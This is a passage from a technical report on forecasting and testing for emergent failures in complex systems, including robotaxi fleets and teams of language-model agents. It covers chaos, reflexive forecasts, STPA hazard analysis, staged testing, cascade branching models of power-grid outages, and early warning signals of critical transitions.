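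*t* = (1/Λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose errors grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every second, so that Λ is 1 per second. If the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerance, the horizon is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 seconds. An instrument a thousand times more accurate extends the horizon by only another 6.9 seconds, to 13.8. If errors grew by the same factor every day instead, the same improvement would add about a week.

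Chaos thus limits forecasts of particular events but does not prevent forecasts of frequencies. Braverman and colleagues note that weather forecasters may be unable to say whether it will rain on Wednesday but can give a fairly accurate distribution of temperatures for 1 September next year.

It is also unclear how far the formula applies to groups of AI agents, since Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic case in which to measure Λ. Many emergent failures do not need chaos. In the retry example, the overloaded database's queue grows at a steady rate, so a forecaster who miscounts it by 100 at the start will be wrong by only about 100 an hour later.

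The same database is also sensitive to how long a freeze lasts. It recovers from a very short freeze but not from one of ten seconds, so the outcome changes at some length in between. A tiny error in measuring the freeze could reverse the forecast if the freeze is close to that length, but even a large error makes no difference if it is much shorter or longer.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

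*Reflexivity* is the feedback between what agents believe about a system and what the system does. *Mastering Uncertainty* (Sornette, 2025) lists it with herding and borrowing among the causes of financial bubbles and crashes. Reflexivity also creates a problem for anyone who publishes a forecast because, unlike the weather, agents can react to the forecast, as drivers do to traffic reports.

Suppose 90 cars a minute would normally cross a bridge, but one driver takes another route for every two cars the published forecast is above 60. If the forecast is 90, 15 drivers turn away and 75 cross, so publishing the forecast has made it false. A forecaster who understands how drivers react can publish 80 instead. Ten drivers then turn away, 80 cross, and the forecast is correct.

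Let *R*(*f*) be the outcome when the forecast *f* is published. The forecast is correct only if *R*(*f*) = *f*. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between zero and some maximum, and the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes, at least one correct forecast exists. The graph of *R* starts on or above the line where outcome equals forecast and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere.

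Identical agents can make the outcome jump when a forecast changes only slightly. Suppose that 40 of the 90 drivers use the same navigation program, which avoids the bridge whenever the forecast exceeds 70, while the others ignore the forecast. Any forecast above 70 leaves 50 cars on the bridge, and any other forecast leaves all 90, so no published forecast would be right. A private forecast could be right because drivers would not react to it. The problem could also be removed by having the programs react at many different thresholds.

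A forecast can also make itself true. If depositors believe a prediction that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If they believe it will survive, they leave their money there and it does. Either forecast would be correct once published, so knowing how depositors react is not enough to predict the outcome. But reflexivity does not spoil every public forecast. Sornette's group posted a warning about American house prices in June 2005, and he counts it as a success because prices peaked in 2006.

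The best forecast for an operator may be one that lets them prevent the failure it predicts. If Waymo had predicted that the queue would overflow at five and stopped new rides early enough to avoid it, the prediction would have been false but very useful. A prediction that the queue would overflow unless new rides stopped would have been true as well as useful.

### Prediction at a coarser scale

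Sornette answers Wolfram by arguing that predictability depends on the level of description. The air molecules in a room move chaotically, yet the air's pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. *Coarse-graining* means replacing a detailed description with one that makes fewer distinctions. This helps a forecaster if the coarse description has a rule of its own, so that its future does not depend on the details left out.

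The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for such rules in 2006. They used the simplest one-dimensional automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. One of them, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. It makes a cell black if all three cells are black, or if only one of the three is black and that one is a neighbour.

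Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into groups of three and drew each group as a single coarse cell, black only if all three cells in it were black. They found that three steps of rule 146 always have the same effect on the coarse cells as one step of rule 128. Under rule 128, a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, so black regions shrink from their edges. If nine black coarse cells stand in a row between white ones, five coarse steps will remove them, so one can predict that after 15 steps of rule 146 no all-black group will be left there, whatever the surrounding details. Changing a detail inside a white group can cause differences that spread without limit through the original pattern, but the coarse forecast stays exactly right.

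Israeli and Goldenfeld also simplified rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. They grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only whether each pair held no cars, one or two. The resulting three-colour automaton tracks the traffic jams but not where each car is within its pair. The formula of De Marzo and colleagues for opinions in a group is a similar simplification, because a forecaster can use it without knowing which agents hold which view.

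Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white exchanged. The researchers suspected that they had lacked computing power and that larger groups of cells would work for these rules too.

The figure of 240 makes prediction look easier than it is, because some of the successes are almost trivial. One way to coarse-grain rule 110, a proven universal computer, merges just two of the 64 possible groups of six cells, which hardly simplifies anything. Another singles out a five-cell pattern that rule 110 can never produce and treats all other patterns alike. It correctly but uselessly predicts that the pattern will not appear after the start. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites this second coarse-graining as evidence that irreducibility disappears at a coarser scale, but it discards everything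 one might want to know about rule 110. Israeli and Goldenfeld had a better example in a universal automaton with 14 states. After they filled in the unspecified parts of its rule in a convenient way, its coarse version correctly tracked several kinds of lasting structure.

Repeated coarse-graining can also fail. Physicists often simplify a material's description repeatedly until it reaches a fixed form that reveals the material's phase. *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (Watson, Onorati and Cubitt, 2021) constructs a case in which a computer can carry out every step efficiently and the description always approaches one of two final forms, but no algorithm can determine in general which one. The problem remains even if the starting values are known exactly, so better data would not help here, although it does with chaos. Like the result of Gu and colleagues, this one depends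 on an infinite lattice.

A more ordinary limit is that the coarse description may omit details the prediction needs. For example, the number of requests waiting for Waymo's remote staff is enough to estimate the next car's delay, but not to predict which junction will be blocked when an ambulance arrives.

Someone may find a useful coarse description of a system by observing it, even if nobody can derive one from the rules. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) defines emergence as an observer finding a short, predictive large-scale model that they could not have derived from the small-scale rules alone. By that definition, an emergent phenomenon is predictable, but only after someone has observed enough of it.

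### Degrees of prediction

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating prediction as all or nothing. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that scientists measure predictive success by degree, for example with the Brier score. For each occasion, this score adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). It then averages these totals over all occasions. With two possible outcomes, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Suppose that it rains on ten days in a row and two forecasters each expect rain on six of them. The one who is always 60% confident scores 0.48, while the one who is always 90% confident does worse, scoring 0.66, even though both are right equally often.

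By this standard, an operator can make a meaningful forecast without saying exactly when a failure will happen. She might give a 20% chance that the next large power cut will overwhelm the remote staff, although it would take many power cuts to show whether 20% was a good estimate. Estimating such frequencies, recognising designs prone to overload and forecasting a short way ahead are all compatible with the four arguments. If she knew the rules and exact state of one finite system, she could even work out what it would eventually do, given enough time. The arguments rule out a single method that predicts every system exactly, however far ahead she looks and however roughly she has measured the starting state.

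## Can analysis and testing find these failures before deployment?

Designers can remove a cause of failure without knowing when the failure would happen, if they find out in time that the design allows it. Safety researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about how often designers can do this, and their disagreement shapes the methods now available for fleets and teams of AI agents.

### The dispute over normal accidents

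Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, partly because redundancy, the usual remedy, can backfire. Spare parts and extra checks make a system more complex and encourage people to take risks. Dulac and colleagues recount his example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

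*Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) responded with counterexamples from Berkeley researchers' fieldwork in American air traffic control, on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and at PG&E, the utility whose substation burned in San Francisco in 2025. All three ran hazardous technology with far fewer failures than theories of organisation predicted. The researchers called them *high-reliability organisations* and credited habits such as paying constant attention to small failures and letting front-line staff decide in a crisis, as on a carrier, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

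Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, rejects both positions. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, by keeping aircraft apart and dividing the sky into sectors with few handovers. If so, the Berkeley cases fit Perrow's theory rather than refute it. The Berkeley group also chose organisations for their good records, so it could not tell whether others with the same habits had done worse. The sailor's authority works because aborting a landing over open sea is almost always safe. But a pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may meet an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Having a robotaxi stop in a junction to wait for advice also assumes that stopping is safe.

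Perrow's predictions were little better. He put nuclear weapons and airliners in the dangerous corner of his grid, yet nobody has accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he placed lower, has always been dangerous. Leveson and colleagues attribute these errors to his rating whole industries when designs within an industry differ. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred how tightly coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it failed, which would make the theory circular.

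His claim that accidents are inevitable is almost impossible to test, because, as *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, no clean record rules out a future accident. But a clean record does suggest an upper limit on how often accidents happen. If the chance of an accident were 1% a year, there would be a 55% chance of going 60 years without one. At 5% a year, that chance would be only 5%.

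The weaker claim, that complex and tightly coupled plants fail more often than others, can be tested, but *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) found that very few people had tried. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) studied 70 American oil refineries from 1993 to 1997. It treated a plant's resources as a factor in how tightly coupled the plant is, and found a statistically significant link between resources and reliability. This result supports a tendency, which is much weaker than the title's claim that the theory was validated.

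Leveson claims that accidents happen when people and machines don't adequately control the interactions among parts. This is also hard to refute, because after any accident someone can name a control that would have prevented it. Most of the evidence consists of applications of Leveson's method. In a model of NASA's programme to return to the Moon, for example, Leveson's group found that pressing for faster development shortened the schedule by less than 2% and made the design much less safe. Managers found this surprising and persuasive. But nobody in these applications compared accident rates with and without the method, so the case for it depends on whether it helps analysts find things they would otherwise miss.

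### Safety as a control problem

In 1999, the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part did what its specification required. Its legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, which was normal. The programmers had been told that this signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. Leveson and colleagues use the case to distinguish reliability from safety. An engineer can establish that a valve is reliable by examining it alone, but whether it is safe depends on the plant around it.

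Leveson's model of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), therefore describes a system as layers of controllers. Each controller sends commands to the layer below and receives feedback from it. A *safety constraint* is a condition that the controllers must maintain, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A *process model* is a controller's picture of what it controls, and many accidents happen because that picture is wrong, as the lander's was. Controls can also weaken over the years, until a small deviation can cause a disaster.

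STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure for applying this model before anything goes wrong. Leveson has a separate method for investigating accidents. For example, STPA could be applied to a robotaxi fleet whose cars ask a remote worker for confirmation at some dark traffic signals.

The analysts begin with the *losses* they want to prevent, such as injuries in a collision or harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late. They then name the *hazards*, which are system states that can lead to a loss. Examples are a car driving into cross traffic and a car standing in a live lane. Each hazard leads to a safety constraint. For example, no car may block a lane for longer than a set time. An engineer who tests one car only for collisions would count a stationary car as a success, even if it was blocking a lane.

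Next, the analysts draw the *control structure*. Each car controls its own steering and brakes. Remote workers receive requests from the cars and send back answers. Fleet managers decide how many workers are on duty and can suspend new rides. City dispatchers can reach the company only by telephone. The drawing shows that hundreds of cars depend on one pool of workers. If no arrow carries the length of the queue to the managers, they cannot know when to suspend new rides.

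The analysts then go through every command and look for *unsafe control actions*, which come in four types.

| | A worker confirms that a car may go | Managers suspend new rides |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing when needed** | The car stays in the junction | More cars enter the dark area |
| **Given when unsafe** | The car pulls out in front of a fire engine | People cannot leave an area that the city is evacuating |
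| **Too early or too late** | The answer comes after the junction has jammed | Hundreds of cars have already stopped |
| **Ended too soon or kept too long** | Does not apply to a single answer | Rides resume while signals are still dark |

Finally, they write *scenarios* that explain how each entry could come about. An answer could come late because a worker misread the scene, because the cellular link failed, or because more requests arrived than the staff could handle. Requests could surge if a power cut darkened many signals at once and every car followed the same confirmation rule. That is roughly what happened to Waymo, and a careful team would probably have raised it, though this is easier to say afterwards. A team could also have stopped at the failed link, which outside experts first suspected. The drawing could have exposed the gaps that Waymo later filled with an alert, which gives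 managers feedback, and with a way to mark blacked-out regions, which gives them a new command.

However, STPA does not produce probabilities. Suppose 800 cars each cross six dark signals an hour, for a total of 80 crossings a minute, and the staff can answer 60 requests a minute. If the cars request help at 70% of crossings, the staff receive 56 requests a minute and keep up. If the cars request help at 80%, the staff receive 64 and the queue grows until the blackout ends. The table above is the same in both cases, so the company has to measure how often its cars request help, or run a test, to tell them apart.

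### Testing at the right scale

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, gives the fullest practical guidance for teams of language-model agents. It addresses organisations that control all the agents involved and recommends four stages: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated sandbox, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. If one stage's results contradict the previous stage's, the testers should find out why before continuing.

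Reid and colleagues describe simulation as the main method of testing before deployment. Unlike tests with single prompts, it can reveal behaviour that develops only over several rounds of messages, like the bias in the naming game. Testers can also cut communications, insert a malfunctioning agent, or keep adding agents until the group's behaviour changes abruptly. But a simulation includes only the connections its builders thought of, and the more realistic it is, the harder it is to match to a particular deployment. Its results also go out of date quickly, because, as Reid and colleagues warn, rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent.

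*Fault injection* means breaking something on purpose in a running system. The best-known example is Chaos Monkey, a program Netflix uses to shut down its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Such a test includes connections that nobody has listed, because it uses the real system. But customers suffer if it goes badly, so engineers keep the faults small. A robotaxi company, for example, can't switch off a third of a city's traffic lights to test how its fleet responds.

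In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a system to a small share of users and expands the release if nothing goes wrong. This also tests the real system under real conditions, but the company has to wait for a trigger to occur on its own.

Any of these tests can miss a metastable failure if it runs at too small a scale. The database in the earlier example had a capacity of 300 queries a second and was vulnerable only above 150 new queries a second. Suppose engineers release the application to 10% of its users, then half, then all, so the database receives 28, 140 and then 280 new queries a second. At the two smaller loads, the database recovers if the engineers freeze it for ten seconds. At full load, the same freeze causes a failure that does not end. If the engineers never inject a freeze, even the full release looks healthy until a real freeze occurs.

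A small test can reproduce this failure if capacity is scaled down along with the load. A database that can answer only 30 queries a second, with 28 arriving, fails just as the large one does. Pilots tend to have too much capacity for their load, which makes failure look less likely than it would be at full scale. Reid and colleagues note that a pilot often has closer human oversight than the company plans for full deployment, which can mask coordination problems. For example, a pilot with fifty cars and a dozen attentive remote workers may never produce a queue.

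Keeping the proportions right is not enough when a loop strengthens with the number of agents. A stopped robotaxi blocks more robotaxis if there are more of them in the street. The *propagation rate*, written λ, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. Suppose that λ = *n*/1,000 for a fleet of *n* cars in one district. While λ is below 1, a single breakdown leads on average to

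1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ)

stopped cars, including the one that broke down. With 100 cars the average is 1.1, and with 500 it is 2. A straight line through those two results predicts 2.9 for 900 cars, but the formula gives 10, and at 1,000 cars the sum has no limit. Testers who had measured λ itself would have found 0.1 and then 0.5, and could have seen the danger coming. It is therefore more informative to measure how strongly one failure causes others than to count how many failures a small test produces.

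### Predicting the performance of agent teams

Teams of language-model agents also behave differently as they grow. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the amount of text each agent processed while building software fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose in larger teams. This result concerns the amount of processing rather than failure, but extrapolating from teams of two and four would have wrongly predicted that the amount would keep falling.

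*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt so far to predict which kind of team works best. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct exchanges between agents. The study tested up to nine models on each of six benchmarks, which included financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in Minecraft, for a total of 260 combinations. Teams and single agents had the same overall computing budget, so that a team could not score higher just by doing more work.

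The results depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study filings and news in parallel. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Across all the benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

| | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level error amplification |
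|---|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| **Independent** | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| **Decentralised** | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| **Centralised** | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| **Hybrid** | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The study claims that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent teams actually fail about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times, as the middle column shows using average success rates. (Kim and colleagues put the ratio for teams at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.) The larger figures are hard to interpret because the same paper records no coordination failures in independent teams. The measure also had no significant effect of its own on success once the researchers took other factors into account. The safer conclusion is that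 teams whose agents check one another's work do better than teams whose agents do not.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula with 20 parameters to predict success rates. It explained about 37% of the variation in results not used in the fitting. A simpler formula that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added little.

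The full formula did better at choosing among the five arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of the held-back combinations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a rule based on the model's ability alone. Kim and Liu (2026) call these cases "unseen tasks" in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for Google. But the cases came from the same benchmarks as the data used to fit the formula, and according to the paper, success rates on an entirely new kind of task are difficult to predict.

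A harder test used the web research benchmark and three models released after those in the study. For each model, the formula predicted that a hybrid team would do best, completing 56% of tasks. The hybrid teams actually completed 39% to 44%, and the best team was always a centralised or decentralised one, which completed 48% to 50%. The formula's 15 predictions for these models were off by only 7.7 percentage points on average, but an error of that size can still lead to the wrong choice of team when the alternatives are only a few points apart.

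### From averages to rare failures

An average success rate helps a company choose a design, but it is little help in estimating rare failures. Kim and colleagues ran each combination on between 20 and 100 tasks. If a failure has probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* runs without that failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A hundred runs without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. To show with the same confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs without one. If a company's agents do 10,000 tasks a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs would happen about once a day on average.

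Averages also don't show whether failures happen together. Imagine two fleets of 1,000 cars, where each car is stuck for one hour in every thousand. In one fleet the cars get stuck independently, so about one is stuck at a time and a tow truck can deal with it. In the other, all the cars get stuck during the same hour. Each car's average is the same, and testing one car at a time cannot distinguish the fleets.

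Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a *safety factor* to allow for the difference between simulation and reality. The less one trusts the simulation, the larger the factor should be. This is sensible for common failures, but if the simulation produced no failures, the result is zero however large the factor. A fixed factor also fails near a threshold. In the example of the 800 cars, a modest rise in how often they ask for help is enough to make overflow certain where before there was none.

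For rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer deliberate stress tests to many repeated normal runs. If the trigger is known, these tests can also help estimate how often the failure will happen, because the expected number of failures is the number of triggers multiplied by the chance that a trigger leads to failure. Suppose that large power cuts hit a city twice a year, according to the utility's records, and that the queue for remote help overflows in six out of ten simulated power cuts. The company should then expect about 1.2 overflows a year, and it can calculate this before the first one happens. The estimate is reliable only if the simulated cars ask for help as real cars would, and it leaves out any trigger that nobody thought to simulate.

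## Can statistics say how large a cascade will be, or when one is near?

An estimate of 1.2 overflows a year doesn't give the size of each overflow or the timing of the next. Engineers have studied the sizes of cascades mainly in power grids, where utilities record every line that fails. Ecologists and climate scientists have done most of the work on timing, looking for changes in a system's fluctuations before it collapses. So far, forecasts of size have worked much better than forecasts of timing.

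### Identical triggers, different cascades

A *branching process* models a cascade in stages. Each failure independently causes a random number of failures in the next stage, and the average of that number is the propagation rate, λ. Most studies assume that the number follows a Poisson distribution, which is reasonable when one failure has a small chance of causing each of many others. The cascade ends at the first stage with no failures.

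If λ is below 1, a cascade has 1/(1 − λ) failures on average, counting the first, as with the stopped robotaxis, but few cascades are close to that average. The chance that a failure causes no others is e^(−λ), so at λ = 0.9 about 41% of cascades end with the first failure. A few very large cascades raise the average to 10, and the standard deviation is 30.

If λ is above 1, the average has no limit, yet most cascades still die out. Let *q* be the probability that a cascade started by one failure dies out. This happens only if each failure it causes also starts a cascade that dies out. With *j* such failures the probability is *q* to the power *j*, and averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

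*q* = e^(λ(*q* − 1)).

At λ = 1.1 the solution is about 0.82, so about 82% of triggers die out, after about 11 failures on average. The other 18% grow until the system runs out of parts to fail. The triggers are identical in this model, so an operator could not tell which ones will grow by inspecting them.

In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) simulated the process in systems of up to 200,000 parts. When λ was below 1, very large cascades were exponentially rare. When λ was exactly 1, the sizes followed a *power law*, in which the chance of at least *n* failures falls only as 1/√*n*, so a cascade a hundred times as large is only a tenth as likely. When λ was above 1, almost all cascades were either small or enormous.

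Researchers disagree about which pattern real grids follow. Records of past blackouts suggest a power law, but several simulations have produced the two separate groups. Kornbluth and colleagues got both patterns from simulated grids by changing how much spare capacity the lines had and how overloaded lines failed. In a simplified model of the western American grid, built to survive the loss of any one line, the largest blackouts typically took out about 40% of the lines if all overloaded lines failed together, and 6% if only the most overloaded line failed at each step. If real blackouts follow a power law, forecasters can use medium-sized ones to roughly estimate how common large ones are. If they fall into two groups, a grid could have decades of small failures that are no help in predicting the size of a big one.

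### Measuring λ from outage records

Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, estimated λ from nine years of outages on a grid of about 200 lines. They grouped the outages by timing alone. An outage counted as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one, because operators usually finish responding within an hour. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute marked a new stage, because automatic protection acts within a minute. This gave 226 cascades with 396 outages, 296 in first stages and 100 in later ones. Any outage could have led to others, so they divided the 100 later outages by all 396 to get a λ of about 0.25.

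This method needs much less data than counting large cascades directly. Ren and Dobson calculated that it estimates the chance of a cascade with more than five outages more precisely from one year of records, about 25 cascades, than direct counting does from nine years. The calculation assumes that the model is right and that the distribution of initial outages is already known.

Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, applied the method to 8,864 outages that another utility recorded over ten years. With more data, they could estimate λ separately for each stage.

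| Stage | Outages | Outages per outage in the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6,254 | |
| **1** | 1,143 | 0.18 |
| **2** | 434 | 0.38 |
| **3** | 227 | 0.52 |
| **4** | 155 | 0.68 |
| **5 and later** | | about 0.75 |

The overall average of 0.29 greatly understates the danger of a cascade that has already spread. An outage in the first stage leads to about 1.4 outages in total, and one in the fourth stage leads to about 4.

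Lost lines weaken a grid, which could explain why λ rises. But λ would also appear to rise if it were constant within each cascade and higher on stormy days than on calm ones. Suppose 90 initial outages happen in calm weather with λ = 0.1 and 10 happen in storms with λ = 0.7. The next stage has 9 + 7 = 16 outages, the one after has 5.8, and then 3.5. The apparent rates are 0.16, 0.36 and 0.61, close to the observed rates. They rise because nearly all the cascades that last are in storms. Forecasters can use the table without knowing which explanation is right, but engineers need to know in order to decide what to fix.

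With these rates, Dobson and Carreras could predict how many lines would fail in total after any number of initial outages. If five lines fail at the start, for example, the average total is about seven, and the model also gives the probability of a total of 20 or 50. The predicted totals matched the recorded ones well.

Neither study tested its predictions on outages other than those it had used to estimate λ. In *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, Qi, Ju and Sun (2014) estimated their rates from a small number of cascades and compared the result with a much larger set. The match was good, but all the cascades came from a simulator rather than a real grid.

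### The trouble with the largest cascades

The match is also weakest for the largest cascades, which matter most. Ren and Dobson left out about 260 outages from a two-day episode because the records lacked times, and these may have included their largest cascades. The longest cascade in Dobson and Carreras's data had 110 stages. But if λ stayed at 0.75, the expected number of outages would fall by a quarter at every stage, and the chance of even one cascade that long in ten years would be less than one in a billion.

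Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, described long cascades better by counting their stages instead of their outages. The probability of exactly *k* stages was proportional to 1/*k*ˢ, with *s* about 3. Under this law, a cascade becomes more likely to spread further with each stage. A record of 5,000 cascades has about a 15% chance of including one with 110 stages or more.

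The exponent *s* also changes with conditions. It fell to 2.2 during storms, which raised the chance that a cascade would reach ten stages from 0.4% to 3.7%. An operator can use this to decide when to have extra staff on duty. But with *s* below 3, the variance of the number of stages is infinite in the model, so a single extreme cascade can noticeably change an average taken over years. Dobson calculated that it takes about 1,000 cascades to estimate the chance of a large one to within a factor of 1.5. He said this would take 1.3 years of records, but he seems to have divided by the number of outages a year rather than cascades. At the utility's rate of about 480 cascades a year, it would take about two years.

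### What λ leaves out

These estimates rely on timing, so they also count outages that merely happen close together. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2016) checked for coincidence by giving 10,942 real outages random times. The apparent λ fell from 0.28 to 0.08, so coincidence cannot explain most of the clustering. However, a storm that breaks several lines would still count as a cascade, even if no line's failure caused another's.

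The model also cannot predict which line will fail next, so an operator who knew λ exactly could plan how many repair crews to hire but not where to send them. In the same records, 84% of cascades never went beyond their first stage. When one did spread, the next outage was on the same line in 23% of cases, on a neighbouring line in 17%, and further away in the other 60%. Half of these steps covered more than 100 miles of line.

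A single λ can also understate the risk when two systems affect each other. Qi and colleagues therefore use a table of rates, one for each way one type of failure can cause another. Suppose each failure in a power grid causes, on average, 0.6 more failures in the grid and 0.5 in a communications network, and each communications failure causes 0.6 of its own kind and 0.5 in the grid. Engineers who study either network alone find λ = 0.6 and expect every cascade to die out. But across both networks, each failure causes 1.1 others, so some cascades grow without limit. In general, the largest eigenvalue of the table takes the place of λ, and here it is 1.1. Qi and colleagues found that their simulated grid was closer to the critical value of 1 when they included the links between types of failure.

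A company running a fleet of robotaxis or a team of AI agents could estimate λ from its own logs. With *N* recorded failures, the standard error of the estimate is about √(λ/*N*), so telling 0.9 from 1 with reasonable confidence takes about 360 failures. It may take several times more, since estimates from different samples of Ren and Dobson's data varied almost twice as much as this formula implies. A grid changes slowly enough for an average over several years to be useful, but a team of language-model agents may get a new model or new prompts every few weeks, and each change could alter λ.

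### Critical slowing down

An *early warning signal* is a statistical change in a system's fluctuations that may precede a sudden transition. The best-known signals come from *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a threshold.

Let *x* be the system's distance from its normal state, such as the number of requests in a queue above or below the usual level. The simplest model is

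d*x* = −*kx* d*t* + σ d*W*.

The first term pulls *x* back towards zero at the recovery rate *k*, and the second adds random shocks of strength σ. During a short time d*t*, the pull multiplies *x* by 1 − *k* d*t*, which reduces its variance by a fraction of about 2*k* d*t*. The shocks add σ² d*t* to the variance. The two effects balance when the variance is σ²/(2*k*).

*Autocorrelation* is the correlation between *x* now and *x* after a delay Δ*t*. Over that delay, the pull shrinks the current value by a factor of exp(−*k*Δ*t*), and the new shocks are independent of the current value, so the autocorrelation is exp(−*k*Δ*t*). As *k* falls to zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. For example, if *k* falls from 1 to 0.1 per minute, the variance becomes ten times as large and the autocorrelation over one minute rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

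At many thresholds, called *folds*, a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. The standard equation for a fold is d*y*/d*t* = *r* − *y*², where *r* measures how far conditions are from the threshold. The stable state is *y* = √*r*, and small deviations from it shrink at the rate *k* = 2√*r*. The variance of *y* is then proportional to 1/√*r*, so it doubles only when *r* has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, which is three quarters of the way to the threshold.

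Measuring *k* also takes longer as it falls, because successive observations become more alike and each adds less information. The standard error of an estimate from a record of length *T* is about √(2*k*/*T*). Estimating *k* to within 20% therefore requires a record of about 50/*k*, which is 50 minutes at *k* = 1 per minute and more than eight hours at 0.1 per minute. Conditions must stay nearly constant during that time, or the record mixes different values of *k*. Meanwhile, a random shock becomes more likely to push the system over the threshold early. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) call this a "race against the clock" in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*.

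### False alarms and chance collapses

*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews experiments in which researchers slowly pushed yeast, cyanobacteria and a whole lake towards collapse and observed the expected warning signals beforehand. But the researchers already knew that a threshold existed, and could compare their results with untreated cultures or a neighbouring lake. An operator usually has only one system and does not know whether it is approaching a threshold.

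Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often early warning signals would mislead someone relying on them. They used records from a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters drove to collapse, and an Antarctic ice core covering the end of a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system drifting towards a fold, and generated 500 artificial records from each model. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the records from the stable model set it off, then counted how many records from the drifting model also did.

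| Record | Observations | Caught by rising variance | Caught by comparing the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated population** | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| **Water fleas** | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| **Ice core** | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

Rising variance was no better than a random alarm for the water fleas and the ice core. Comparing how well the two models fit the data worked much better, though the test favours this method because those same two models generated the artificial data. Boettiger and Hastings call their set-up a best case because every drifting system was approaching a fold.

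Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a problem if collapses are rare. Suppose a company checks its system weekly for 10,000 weeks and a collapse follows 100 of those checks. An alarm that catches 25% of collapses goes off correctly 25 times and falsely 495 times. Only about one alarm in 21 is real, so staff would probably soon ignore them all.

Past collapses are also a poor test of the signals. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated populations that lived under constant conditions and were not approaching a threshold, and 266 of them still collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation rose before many of these collapses, more often than in the simulations as a whole. A population that collapses by chance has to move away from its normal size in a quick series of steps, which raises both measures just as slower recovery would.

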